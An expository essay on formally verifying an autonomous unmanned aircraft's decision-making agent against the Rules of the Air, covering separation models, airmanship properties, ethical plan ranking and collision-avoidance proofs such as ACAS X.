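The CAA's *AMC1 Article 7(2) Rules and Procedures for the Operation of UAS* accepts that some SERA requirements are irrelevant to drone operations in the "Specific" category, which need the CAA's authorisation. Operators consider which requirements apply to the intended flight and write them into their operations manual as procedures, which they must then follow. Anyone writing formulas for such an aircraft would have to translate the manual as well as the legislation.

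## The 500-foot rule: adding distance and speed to the model

Verifying a formula about a 500-foot alert can show that the Executive reacts to the alert, but not that the reaction keeps the aircraft 500 feet apart. With an environment model made only of messages, AJPF cannot always distinguish a near miss at 50 feet from a pass at a mile. In 2012, Webster and colleagues therefore built a second environment model in which both aircraft have positions and speeds.

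### A model built from one simulated flight

The team started from an encounter it had already flown in the simulator at Daresbury. The unmanned aircraft is cruising towards a waypoint when another aircraft approaches head-on. The intruder is uncooperative, meaning it holds its course and does nothing to avoid a collision. The unmanned aircraft turns right, passes the intruder, and turns left to resume its route.

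The researchers noted the aircraft's heading before the manoeuvre, after the first turn and after the second, and the time between the turns. They used these values to write a Java model that tracks heading, speed, latitude and longitude. They treated altitude as constant because neither aircraft climbed or descended in the simulator.

The sensor in the model reports any aircraft within 20,000 feet (6,096 metres), whether or not it is on a collision course. Webster and colleagues call it a placeholder, good enough for a scenario with one intruder. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes a more realistic algorithm, which calculates a time value that is positive when two aircraft are converging horizontally and negative when they are diverging. It calculates another time value to determine whether they are converging vertically.

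The team also cut the Executive from 23 plans in this version to the few needed for avoidance. Those plans switch the aircraft into the emergency-avoid phase when the alert arrives and restore the previous phase when it ends. The Executive therefore controls when the manoeuvre begins and ends, but the shape of the turn, from a heading of 0° to 10.6°, comes from the recording.

### A belief that should never appear

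The new formula, property 22, is short:

□¬B(exec, separationUnsafe)

The formula holds if the Executive never believes that separation is unsafe. The statement *separationUnsafe* is true if and only if the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, and the belief enters the database only then. Webster and colleagues conclude that an Executive that satisfies the formula obeys the rule. This also requires that the belief always enters the database when the distance falls below 500 feet. If the Java code failed to add the belief, the formula would hold even during a collision.

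The alert formula has no deadline. If the code is right, property 22 indirectly sets one, because an Executive that turned too late would pass within 500 feet of the intruder. This works as long as the modelled aircraft keep moving while the Executive deliberates.

The aircraft in the model move in steps, so they may be closest between two steps. Webster and colleagues do not give the length of a step. If it were one second, and the aircraft closed at 540 feet per second, the true minimum distance could be about 890 feet when the recorded minimum was 929. That is still well above 500 feet, but with a recorded minimum of 510 feet, the true minimum could be below the limit.

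### Is one checked run more than a test?

With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model has only one possible run, and AJPF found no violation in it. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might call this testing, but they argue that model checking "offers more than software testing, even in this simple case", because AJPF checks every state along the run against a formal property and supplies an error trace if the property fails.

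The reply is not very convincing. A programmer could add a line to an ordinary simulation to measure the distance at every step, stop if it is below 500 feet, and print the history. A model checker adds a search through alternatives, but this run has no alternatives to search, so it is a carefully instrumented test.

The researchers then gave AJPF some alternatives by varying the range of the sensor, to represent a sensor that performs worse than it should. The change took one line of Java:

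`sensorRange = (double) Verify.getInt(5096, 6096);`

AJPF treats this as a choice among the whole numbers of metres from 5,096 to 6,096, which makes 1,001 runs if both endpoints are included. Property 22 held in all of them. Webster and colleagues write that such a check can give a high level of assurance for "all relevant cases", but these runs differ in only one number, and all of them have a single intruder approaching from straight ahead on a fixed course.

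In the 2012 paper, the minimum separation is 1,129 feet with the longest sensor range and 944 feet with the shortest, both about 5.6% of the range. A constant ratio is expected, because the modelled aircraft turns instantly when the alert arrives and both aircraft then fly straight, so starting the encounter closer shrinks the whole triangle in proportion. On that basis, one metre of sensor range changes the separation by about two inches, so the sweep is unlikely to have missed a violation between two neighbouring values. It also follows that only the run with the shortest range really mattered, and that the model would not break the 500-foot rule until the range fell to about 8,900 feet. The sweep stopped at 16,700 feet, which the researchers chose because it was about 1,000 metres below the maximum.

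A sweep down to the point of failure would have been more useful to an engineer, who could then have specified the detection range the sensor needs.

### Checking the model against the simulator

The researchers compared the model with the flight simulator, using a sensor range of 20,000 feet in both. The aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in the simulator.

They suspected that the model's instant turn caused the discrepancy. In the simulator, the aircraft turned at 0.83° per second, so it needed about 13 seconds to reach its new heading. When they added this turn rate to the model, the separation fell to 929 feet. They then repeated the sweep, and property 22 still held for every sensor range.

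Neither paper gives the separation at the shortest range, either after the correction or in the simulator, but both figures can be estimated. A gradual turn should take roughly the same distance off the separation wherever the encounter begins, so shortening the range should again reduce the separation by about 185 feet.

| Sensor range | Model with instant turns | Model with turn rate | Simulator |
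|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 ft | 1,129 ft | 929 ft | 820 ft |
| 16,700 ft | 944 ft | about 744 ft (estimate) | about 635 ft (estimate) |

At the longest range, the aircraft in the corrected model clears the 500-foot limit by 429 feet, and the remaining error of 109 feet is a quarter of that margin. At the shortest range, the estimated margin is 244 feet, and the same error would be nearly half of it. The aircraft probably still stays at least 500 feet away, but with much less room than in the first model. By the same estimate, the simulated aircraft would break the rule at a sensor range of about 14,300 feet rather than 8,900.

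Both versions of the model overstate the separation, so the agent could pass the check and still fly too close. The simplest precaution would be to raise the limit in the model from 500 feet to, say, 650, to allow for the known error.

The comparison is also less independent than it looks, because the researchers took the headings and turn rate from the same simulated flight they used to judge the model. Some agreement was therefore to be expected. A better test would predict the separation for a flight not used to build the model, such as one with the shortest sensor range.

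Webster and colleagues suggest that roll could explain part of the remaining difference, since the simulated aircraft has to bank before it turns and the modelled one does not. The autopilot may also contribute. Cameron and colleagues designed its heading controller to turn at up to 3° per second, and it appears to set the bank angle according to how far the aircraft still has to turn. A turn of 10.6° would then be gentle and become gentler towards the end, whereas the model turns at a constant rate. If so, the rate of 0.83° per second is specific to this manoeuvre and would be wrong for a larger turn.

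The simulator is a model too, based on a light aircraft, so the 820 feet is not a measurement from a real flight.

### More physics, fewer situations

Adding positions made it possible to check the distance rule, but it also reduced the variety of situations the Executive faced. In the head-on encounter, the alert arrives once, during a steady cruise, and ends once. A fault like the one the researchers planted in 2011, which appears only when an alert coincides with a request to change heading, could easily go undetected in all 1,001 runs.

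Webster and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. A model without physical quantities limits the rules that an engineer can state, while a model with them may never lead the agent into some of its branches. They note that many models are possible between these extremes, since a sensor alert could carry a heading, or a heading and a speed, to any number of decimal places. They advise using several models with different amounts of detail.

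This is sensible, but somebody then has to combine the results. The message-only check indicates that the Executive always responds to an alert, and the distance check indicates that a response at 16,700 feet or more leaves enough room. Together they support the 500-foot rule only for encounters like the modelled one, and only if the full Executive responds as promptly as the cut-down version did.

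They also suggest varying the intruder's starting point, speed and heading. Combining ten values of each with the 1,001 sensor ranges would require about a million runs. At one minute per run, AJPF would take nearly two years.

### Proof without trying values

A proof about moving aircraft can leave the numbers as symbols, just as a proof that the angles of a triangle add up to 180° covers every triangle without measuring any. *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers* (Platzer and Clarke, 2009) gives such a proof for a roundabout manoeuvre. Aircraft that come too close agree on a centre point and curve right to join a circle around it. They follow the circle to the left, then leave it in their original directions.

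Platzer and Clarke wrote the manoeuvre as a hybrid program, which combines discrete decisions with differential equations for motion. In their logic, the formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. A run may stop at any moment, so the formula means that φ holds throughout the flight.

The part on the circle shows how one argument can cover infinitely many flights. Let x and y be the positions of two aircraft, d and e their velocities, c the centre of the circle and ω the rate at which they go round it. The symbol ⊥ means "turned through a right angle". On the circle,

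d = ω(x − c)⊥ and e = ω(y − c)⊥

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d − e = ω(x − y)⊥

The left side is the velocity of one aircraft relative to the other, and x − y is the line between them. The relative velocity is therefore always at right angles to that line, so the distance between the aircraft cannot change. If they are a safe distance p apart when they join the circle, they stay that far apart until they leave it. This holds for every starting position, speed and radius, and it holds at every moment, so a near miss cannot go undetected between time steps.

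Joining the circle is harder to analyse, so Platzer and Clarke used a generous bound. The entry curve takes a limited time and each aircraft has a limited speed, so the two can only get so much closer. It is enough if they begin at least

f = √2(p + ⅔πr)

apart, where r is the radius of the circle. For two aircraft flying at 100 knots and turning at 3° per second, with p set to 500 feet, this comes to about 10,300 feet. Their theorem prover, KeYmaera, checked a simplified version of the roundabout in 10 seconds for two aircraft and in 31 minutes for five.

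Platzer and Clarke had already rejected instant turns, the shortcut that caused most of the error in the first Liverpool model. They write that such turns are "impossible in midflight" and that a manoeuvre built from them gives pilots advice they cannot follow. They also warned against checking too few starting positions. Other researchers had model checked step-by-step versions of an earlier roundabout manoeuvre and found no collisions between aircraft that met at right angles. Platzer and Clarke's own model checker then found collisions when aircraft approached from other directions.

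Their proof has restrictive assumptions of its own. The aircraft fly in one plane at the same speed, agree on the centre, and start each stage of the manoeuvre at the same moment. The theorem does not cover an intruder that flies on, as in the Liverpool scenario. It also covers only the manoeuvre, not a program that decides to fly it, whereas AJPF ran the Executive's own code. Webster and colleagues respond to the comparison by saying they meant to illustrate a way of gathering certification evidence, which could be applied to other manoeuvres. That describes their aim fairly, but it does not broaden their evidence about distance.

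### ACAS X: a proof and 648 billion tests

Researchers have since applied the same approach to a real system, ACAS X, developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. It chooses its advice from a table of scores that is too large to verify directly as a hybrid system.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked around this in two stages. In the first, they ignored the table, identified a region of positions and speeds for each piece of advice, and proved that following the advice within that region prevents a near mid-air collision, which ACAS X defines as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For aircraft at the same height, the limit in property 22 is therefore the ACAS X threshold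 for a near collision, not a comfortable distance. The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and that the pilot responds within a stated time and with at least a stated acceleration.

In the second stage, they compared the regions with the table's advice at 648 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice. This took about eight days on ten computers with 48 processor cores each. For around 15 billion combinations, the table's advice fell outside the proven region although a provably safe alternative existed. ACAS X could make many of these encounters safe by changing its advice later. When the researchers allowed for one such correction, between 32 million and 899 million cases remained, depending on how quickly and sharply they assumed the pilot would react. Not all of these are dangerous, because the proven regions leave out some safe positions.

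Jeannin and colleagues call their 648 billion comparisons a thorough test "but not a verification", because the comparisons guarantee nothing about the values between the points. Webster and colleagues describe their sweep of 1,001 sensor ranges as formal verification, although it verifies the program only for those values. Jeannin and colleagues' stricter wording is better for a regulator, who needs to know about untested flights.

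*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) replaces the intruder that never changes course with one that makes its own decisions, and treats the encounter as a game between two pilots. It proves that from certain positions one pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, whatever the other does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is more agile in every respect. This intruder is "uncooperative" in a much stronger sense than the Liverpool one, because it may turn or climb into the path of the aircraft trying to avoid it.

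Such proofs take a lot of manual work, and engineers may have to repeat it whenever the design changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduces this work by proving that a change preserves safety, so that the old proof carries over. The paper applies this method to ACAS X, which has two descriptions of each safe region. One refers to all future moments, which makes it convenient for proofs but slow to compute. The other splits the region into cases that an onboard computer can check quickly. Carrying the safety proof from the first description to the second now takes 16 proof commands instead of more than 200.

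Their other example concerns reaction time. It is easiest to prove a controller safe if it reacts the instant something happens, but real software looks at its sensors at intervals. Prebet and Platzer transfer the proof from the first kind of controller to the second by making the second act earlier. Their example is a car that must stop before an obstacle. If it travels at speed v, brakes at rate B and senses continuously, it can wait until it is v²/2B away. If it checks only every T seconds and might be accelerating at rate A in between, it needs an extra distance of

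(A/B + 1)(½AT² + Tv)

At 20 metres per second, with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a check every half second, the car must start braking about 54 metres from the obstacle instead of 40. The Executive polls its subsystems one after another, so a proof about its avoidance manoeuvre would need a similar allowance for the time between sensor checks.

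## Airmanship: unwritten duties and rules a pilot should break

Nearly every formula so far has come from a written rule, but a pilot could obey all of those rules and still take off without looking at the fuel gauge. Under Article 249 of the Air Navigation Order 2016, nothing in the Rules excuses anyone who neglects precautions "required by ordinary aviation practice". The same article lets a pilot depart from the Rules to avoid immediate danger. The Liverpool researchers tried to formalize both parts of airmanship, the extra duties and the justified departures.

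### Fourteen duties from interviews

For their 2014 article, Webster and colleagues interviewed experts and turned the answers into requirements that the Rules do not contain. They wrote these requirements as formulas, Properties 8 to 21, and used AJPF to verify that the Executive satisfied all of them. They present the requirements as a sample of airmanship, not a complete account.

| Duty | Properties | What the Executive must do |
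|---|---|---|
| Pay attention | 8–14 | Keep polling each of its seven subsystems |
| Pursue the mission, then stop | 15, 16 | Keep the goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete, then drop the goal |
| Check fuel | 17–19 | Have a fuel reading when it orders a taxi, cruise or approach route |
| Divert | 20, 21 | Take a new route after a notice of closed airspace |

None of the fourteen tests whether the Executive would break a rule when it should.

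### Is polling the same as paying attention?

The requirement that a commander must pay attention to instructions from air traffic control becomes

□◇B(exec, polled(atc))

The formula requires that, at every point in a run, the Executive will later believe it has polled the radio subsystem, so in an endless run this must happen infinitely often. Five other subsystems have the same formula with the name changed. The formula detects one kind of inattention, since an Executive that got stuck waiting for a taxi route and never polled the radio again would fail.

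An Executive would also satisfy the formula by polling the radio once an hour, or by polling it constantly and discarding every reply. Because *polled(atc)* is only the Executive's own record, a single poll at startup would satisfy the formula for ever if the program never deleted that record. Webster and colleagues note that the Executive deletes these beliefs periodically, but the fault AJPF found in the fuel plans was a missing deletion. Adding □◇¬B(exec, polled(atc)) would guard against the same fault here.

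Polling corresponds roughly to visual scanning, which is only one part of how human pilots keep track of traffic. According to the CAA's *Standardised European Rules of the Air*, effective see-and-avoid also takes information from the radio, a "mental picture" of the traffic and good airmanship.

The formula for the detect-and-avoid sensor is different because the Executive uses that sensor only in the cruise and emergency-avoid phases. If each name stands for a belief of the Executive, property 9 is

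□((¬cruise ∧ ¬emergencyAvoid) ∨ □◇polled(das))

"Infinitely often" is a poor fit for a cruise, because a cruise ends. Once the aircraft has cruised at all, the formula requires polls to recur for the rest of the run, including after the aircraft has parked at Sumburgh. Yet an Executive that never polled the sensor during the cruise but kept polling it at the ramp would pass. AJPF reported no violation, perhaps because the last *polled(das)* stayed in the database after landing, or because the Executive does poll the sensor on the ground, despite the note in the article.

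A better formula could require that during the cruise the Executive never polls the fuel subsystem twice without polling the sensor in between. This relies only on the order of the polls, so it needs no clock, and it would at least stop the Executive from checking everything except traffic.

### Fuel, closed airspace and the mission

Property 18 covers the fuel check before the cruise:

□(A(exec, send(planner, enactRoute, cruise, Num)) ⇒ B(exec, fuel(cruise, level, M)))

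Whenever the Executive orders the planner to put a cruise route into effect, the Executive has a fuel reading. The left-hand side of this formula is an action, so a faulty program cannot avoid the check by failing to record what it is doing, as it could with the taxi formula.

But M can be any number, including zero, so a commander who sees an empty gauge and departs anyway still counts as having checked the fuel. The reading may also be old. The formula labels it with the flight phase, which would rule out a reading left over from taxiing, but the database entry that AJPF printed during the fuel investigation, *fuel(level,200,2)*, had no label. Webster and colleagues assume that the fuel sensor does not report old levels, but the Executive's own database could still contain one.

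The diversion properties concern notices from a Flight Information Service, which broadcasts warnings to pilots. The researchers' example is a smoke cloud that affects airspace within five nautical miles of a point in north-west England, up to 10,000 feet. Property 20 requires that after such a notice the Executive eventually believes it has put a diversion into effect. A belief left over from an earlier diversion could satisfy this. Property 21 is stronger, because it spells out the steps:

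1. The Executive asks the planner for a route, quoting the details of this notice.
2. It then receives a diversion route.
3. It then orders the planner to put the route with that number into effect.

An old belief cannot replace the request in step 1, but it could still replace the route in step 2 because the formula does not link the route to the notice. Neither property sets a deadline, so the aircraft could fly through the smoke first.

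Property 15 is about persistence:

◇(B(exec, missionComplete) R G(exec, completeMission))

G means "has the goal" and R means "releases", so the Executive must keep the goal up to and including the moment when it believes the mission is complete, or forever if that moment never comes. Webster and colleagues call this relatively strict, because the Executive may not abandon a mission it has decided is impossible, and they accept that letting it give up might be better. I think it clearly would be, because a competent pilot with a failing engine stops trying to reach Sumburgh.

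The ◇ at the front also makes the formula weaker than the paper suggests. It is probably there because the Executive acquires the goal only during startup, but it lets the rest of the formula hold from any single moment onwards, even the last moment of the mission. An Executive that dropped its goal for an hour and picked it up again before landing would pass. The formula □(G(exec, completeMission) ⇒ (B(exec, missionComplete) R G(exec, completeMission))) would prevent this.

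Property 16 requires the Executive to stop trying once it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues admit that for a human commander this is almost too obvious to state, but argue that a programmer cannot take it for granted in an autonomous system.

### Turning left because the other aircraft does

The researchers had already programmed a justified departure from the Rules in 2011. When two aircraft meet head-on, the Rules tell each to turn right, which moves them apart. But if the intruder's left wing drops, that suggests it is about to turn left, towards the same side as an unmanned aircraft obeying the rule. Webster and colleagues argue that a rational pilot would then turn left too.

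They rewrote the sensor unit so that its alerts include the intruder's apparent intention, and added plans such as this one:

`+!p makeDecision(objectApproaching(intentionTurnLeft), changeHeading) : B normalFlight(X) <- +intention(turnLeft), +!p handleObjAppr(X)`

This plan works like the corresponding one in the earlier head-on encounter, except that it also records the intruder's intention. Other plans then choose the direction.

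The old head-on formula no longer holds for this agent, so the researchers replaced it with one property for each case. They print the plan for a left turn and the property for a right turn. The other entries below follow by analogy. B *p* is short for B(exec, *p*).

| Intruder's intention | Belief the plan adds | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Turn right | *intention(turnRight)* | □((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(right)) ⇒ B direction(right)) |
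| Turn left | *intention(turnLeft)* | □((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(left)) ⇒ B direction(left)) |
| Unknown | *intention(unknown)* | □((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B intention(unknown)) ⇒ B direction(right)) |

AJPF found that the agent satisfied all three, as well as the left-turn and taxi rules.

Splitting one formula into three created a gap that the original did not have. If the Executive believed that an object was approaching but had stored no intention, the left-hand side of every property would be false, and the aircraft could turn either way without violating any of them. A fourth check could close the gap by requiring the Executive to hold one of the three beliefs about intention whenever it believes an object is approaching.

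The agent also depends more on its sensor. Under the written rule, misreading the angle of the intruder's wings did not matter. Now a gust that tips the intruder to the left could make the unmanned aircraft turn left just as the other pilot turns right, as the Rules require. With a fixed convention, neither pilot has to guess what the other will do. A left turn isn't wrong when the intruder really is turning left, but the agent needs good evidence before it departs from the convention, and the three properties don't require any.

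### Is there really no conflict with the Rules?

Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the new plans make the agent disobey the head-on rule, but they write that "in practice, there is no conflict" because a human pilot would behave similarly and all the Rules are subject to interpretation.

I think they are right that the left turn can be lawful but wrong about why. The rule that "each shall alter its course to the right" cannot be interpreted to allow a left turn. Such a turn is a departure from the Rules, which Article 249 allows only "to the extent necessary" for avoiding immediate danger. The order in force in 2011 had the same exception. The pilot in command must also send the authorities a written account of the departure and its circumstances within ten days.

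The distinction matters to a programmer, because conditions can become formulas. For example:

□((B objectIsApproaching ∧ B direction(left)) ⇒ (B immediateDanger ∧ B rightTurnUnsafe))

During an encounter, the Executive turns left only if it believes that the danger is immediate and that a right turn would not be safe. The published plan and properties contain neither belief. The first belief matters because, at the later distance model's sensor range of 20,000 feet, two aircraft flying at 160 knots each would still be about 37 seconds apart. A lawyer might well ask why the unmanned aircraft did not wait to see what the intruder did next.

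Another formula could require the Executive to send the remote pilot a record of its beliefs at the time. The pilot would need this record for the written account, and a BDI agent is well suited to providing it.

### What survives when the specification changes

In the original check, AJPF tested the agent against an independent standard, the Rules. In the left-turn case, the same researchers decided what the agent should do, wrote plans to make it do that, and rewrote the property to match. If they misjudged the encounter, the program and the property would share the mistake, and the check would still pass.

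The check still shows that dozens of interacting plans produce the intended behaviour on every run. A fault like the one the researchers planted in 2011 would violate the property for an intruder turning right. The properties are short enough for an experienced pilot to read and dispute, which is hardly true of the program. In two of the three cases, the legal rule is still the standard.

The standard for the left turn is expert judgement, so AJPF can check the plans against an independent requirement only if pilots agree on the exception before anyone writes the plans. If the programmers instead adjust the property after the old one fails, the new result is evidence that the code matches their intentions, but not that those intentions are sound.

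### Choosing the least bad plan

The left-turn plan handles one situation that the programmers foresaw. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues tried to cover unforeseen situations. They built an agent that chooses whichever available plan it believes is most ethical, and verified that it does so. The same four researchers, including Webster, had described a prototype in 2013.

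*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, uses an agent language called Ethan, which extends Gwendolen. In normal flight, an Ethan agent uses ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are already verified against the Rules of the Air. The agent starts ethical reasoning only if no plan applies or a plan it has tried has not worked. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. For the experiments, the researchers wrote these plans by hand.

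Earlier "ethical governors" for military systems vetoed unacceptable plans. Ethan instead ranks the plans and chooses the least bad one. This suits an aircraft, which cannot reject every plan and stop in mid-air.

Each concern has the form E(c, φ, i), where c is the context, such as the landing phase, φ is the outcome to avoid, and i is a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. Between two plans, the agent prefers the one whose most serious violation has the lower rank. If those ranks are equal, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank, and if the plans are still tied, it compares them at the next rank down. The first condition in the printed definition mistakenly requires a concern to be more serious than itself, but the examples make the intention clear.

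No number of minor violations can outweigh one serious violation under this ordering.

One scenario, drawn from discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, involves an erratic intruder. The unmanned aircraft meets it head-on and turns right, as the Rules require, but the intruder remains on a collision course. The agent's own plans would only make it turn right again, so it requests alternatives from the planner.

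| Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Rule on turning right (2) |
| Emergency landing | 500-foot rule (2), objects on the ground (3), other aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | Other aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, because the worst violation this risks has rank 2. The intruder matches this turn too. The two remaining plans, an emergency landing and a return to base, both risk a violation of rank 4. The emergency landing also risks one of rank 3, so the agent returns to base and escapes.

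AJPF checked one property for each of the four concerns. The property for collisions with aircraft is

□(B concern(aircraft) ⇒ B othersViolate(aircraft))

The agent chooses a plan that risks hitting an aircraft only if every other untried plan risks it too. It chooses a plan that violates a less serious concern only if the other plans all violate something at least as serious. The researchers let the intruder appear or vanish at any point, so that each plan could succeed or fail. AJPF explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds to check each property.

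These four properties test only the first part of the ordering. Suppose a faulty agent chose the emergency landing after the left turn had failed. The other untried plan, returning to base, also risks hitting an aircraft, the most serious concern on the list, so all four properties would hold even though the agent had made the wrong choice. The four printed properties therefore do not establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option, but Dennis and colleagues write that further properties of the same kind could.

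### Somebody has to supply the ranking

The agent chooses among plans, but Dennis and colleagues say that the concerns and their ranking are "constructed externally". A proof that the agent follows a ranking is therefore not evidence that the ranking is good.

Their paper accidentally illustrates this in another scenario, where the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of staff has wandered onto the right-hand side. The ranks in the text are the reverse of those in the printed code.

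| Plan | What it might damage or hit | Ranks in text | Ranks in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Own aircraft, runway lights | 1, 2 | 4, 3 |
| Turn right | Own aircraft, staff member | 1, 3 | 4, 2 |
| Continue straight on | Crewed aircraft | 4 | 1 |

With the ranks in the text, the agent turns left, as the researchers report. With the ranks in the code and the same definition, it would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft. The listing probably contains a misprint or uses an older convention, since the code for the erratic intruder matches its text. But AJPF would pass both agents if each followed its own ranking.

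The scenario also conflicts with the general policy earlier in the paper, under which damaging the aircraft is more serious than damaging property. On the runway, damaging the lights is more serious than damaging the aircraft, which may be a sensible ranking but is one that somebody had to choose.

The labels on the plans are another source of error because they record only whether a plan violates a concern. A slight chance of hitting one person therefore counts the same as near certainty. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) lists severity and uncertainty among the open problems.

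Asking the people affected to approve the ranking can fail, as an example from Dennis and Fisher (2024), *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, shows. They programmed a smart home with a version of the doctrine of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. Having the lights on had a value of −1, because it used electricity, and people being safe had a value of 10. When a fire broke out in the dark, the occupants needed light to find their way out, but the program ruled out the evacuation because the lights were a bad consequence and a means to safety. Each value looks reasonable, and most people would have approved the list without seeing the problem.

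The researchers address this by also checking the ranking against specific situations. In a later version of the aircraft example, the agent must make an emergency landing and may have up to four options: an empty field, a field with people in it, a field with power lines, or an empty public road. The researchers checked every combination of available options to confirm, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only when there is no empty field. Someone still has to specify the right choice in each situation, but a pilot can choose between a road and a field much more reliably than rank abstract principles.

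### Ethical choice after Ethan

Researchers soon applied the method to machines other than aircraft. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes work on a robot that predicts the consequences of its options before choosing one. Dennis and Fisher also describe a later experiment in which a governor ranked a robot's tasks by Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. AJPF checked every possible comparison between two or three tasks and confirmed that the robot chose a task that violated the third law, which requires self-protection, only when every alternative violated the first or second. The researchers used these laws as a code of ethics for testing, despite what they call "obvious shortcomings".

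Ethan was designed on the assumption that an aircraft is in only one context at a time and that the designers know all the contexts in advance. According to *Formal Raising* (2026), Ghosh and Smith have since used a drone to demonstrate a method that allows for changing surroundings and several agents. It combines formal verification with deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Formal Raising* credits Dennis and colleagues' ranking of plans. It proposes ethical verification throughout an AI system's development, with priorities that developers can configure and explanations of how the system resolves conflicts.

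Other researchers now check ethical behaviour while a system is running, as in *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), or in experiments, as in *REBAR* (2026). *REBAR* scores a quadrotor that searches an area for military targets, such as a mobile radar, and has to distinguish them from civilian bystanders. Its developers broke five ethical principles down into 135 things that an observer can measure. Unlike AJPF, such an experiment can reveal that the aircraft has mistaken a bystander for a target, but only in the situations the experimenters staged.

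## Rules that resisted formalization

The researchers mostly chose rules that looked clear. Webster and colleagues left others out partly because they relied on notions such as "likelihood", "knowledge" and "expectation". Better software would help with some of the difficult rules but not with others. A rule can resist translation for three different reasons:

- The logic cannot express it. "Always" and "eventually" cannot state a deadline in seconds, for example.
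- The model lacks the quantity. Nobody can check a rule about taxiways against a model that has none.
- The law leaves the meaning to human judgement. The Rules do not say how many degrees off the nose still counts as "approximately" head-on.

A more expressive logic deals with the first problem, and a more detailed model deals with the second. No tool can solve the third, because someone with the authority has to decide what the words mean.

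The table sorts the difficult wording in *The Rules of the Air Regulations 2007* by type.

| Type of wording | Example | What researchers tried or proposed | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | "approximately so", "danger of collision" (rule 10) | A sensor that makes the judgement; numerical thresholds | Model and law |
| Urgency without a deadline | "as soon as it is possible" (rule 14) | Next-state operator; a time limit | Logic, model and law |
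| Reasonable effort | "reasonably practicable" (rule 7) | Leaving the words out | Law |
| Knowledge and intention | "ought reasonably to know" (rule 12) | Belief operator; a sensor that reports intentions | Model and law |
| Exceptions | "unless ground signals otherwise indicate" (rule 12) | One proposition for every exception | Model |
| Open-ended exceptions | "unless good aviation practice demands otherwise" (rule 14) | Nothing specific | Law |
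| Skill | "a competent observer" (rule 23) | Leaving the rule out | Law |

### How nearly head-on is head-on?

Rule 10 applies when two aircraft approach "head-on, or approximately so" and there is "danger of collision". The Liverpool formulas replace both phrases with a single proposition, *objectIsApproaching* in 2011 and *intruderAircraft* in 2014, and the researchers assume that the sensor reports it correctly. The engineer who designs the sensor therefore decides how far from straight ahead another aircraft can be before rule 10 stops applying, and model checking does not cover that decision.

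Carreño, Moscato and colleagues, in *Interpretation and Formalization of the Right-of-Way Rules*, put the decision into the formal definition instead. They worked on the US version of the rule, which says "head-on, or nearly so". Each aircraft is a point on a flat map with a position s and a velocity v. If both keep flying straight, the time until they are closest is

t = −((s₀ − s₁) · (v₀ − v₁)) / ‖v₀ − v₁‖²

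and the distance between them at that moment, the horizontal miss distance, is

‖(s₀ − s₁) + t(v₀ − v₁)‖

An encounter is head-on, or nearly so, if each aircraft is ahead of the other, the miss distance is below a threshold δ, and their tracks differ by 180° plus or minus an angle θ. An earlier formalization accepted only exactly opposite, perfectly aligned tracks, which real aircraft would almost never fly.

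Carreño and colleagues leave the thresholds open, since a suitable miss distance depends on the type of operation. The choice can determine whether the aircraft have to turn. Suppose one aircraft is flying north at 160 knots, and another is flying south at the same speed, ten nautical miles ahead and half a mile to the east. They will pass half a mile apart after about 113 seconds. If the miss-distance threshold δ is a quarter of a mile, this is not a head-on encounter and both can carry on. If δ is a mile, the encounter counts as head-on and the rule requires both to turn right, which takes each towards the other's track.

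The researchers could still prove useful theorems without fixing the thresholds δ and θ. They used the theorem prover PVS to show that, under their definitions, two aircraft never both have right of way, whatever non-negative values the thresholds take.

Carreño and colleagues also exposed a gap in the legal text. Once one of two converging aircraft has crossed the other's track, each may be on the other's right. The US rule gives right of way to "the aircraft to the other's right", so read literally, it gives right of way to both. The researchers decided that neither has it. The UK's rule 9 required the aircraft "which has the other on its right" to give way, so in the same position both would have had to give way, and a British team could not simply have copied the American definition.

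"Likely" is another vague term. Rule 7 requires the commander to find out whether instrument conditions prevail on the route "or are likely to prevail". PRISM can compare a probability with a threshold, and a meteorologist could supply the weather model, but the rule does not specify whether "likely" means more than 50% or more than 90%.

### Moving clear of the landing area

Rule 14(4) requires an aircraft that has landed to "move clear of the landing area as soon as it is possible". The UK kept this rule almost word for word when it replaced the Regulations in 2015. In their 2014 article, Webster and colleagues use it as an example of a rule that may need a more expressive logic. "Eventually" is too weak because it would let the aircraft stay on the runway for any length of time before moving. They suggest two alternatives but do not give a complete formula for either.

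One is the next-state operator, ○, where ○p means that p is true in the next state of the run. If *landed* stands for the Executive's belief that it has landed, and *leave* for its order to taxi off the runway, the formula could be

□(landed ⇒ ○leave)

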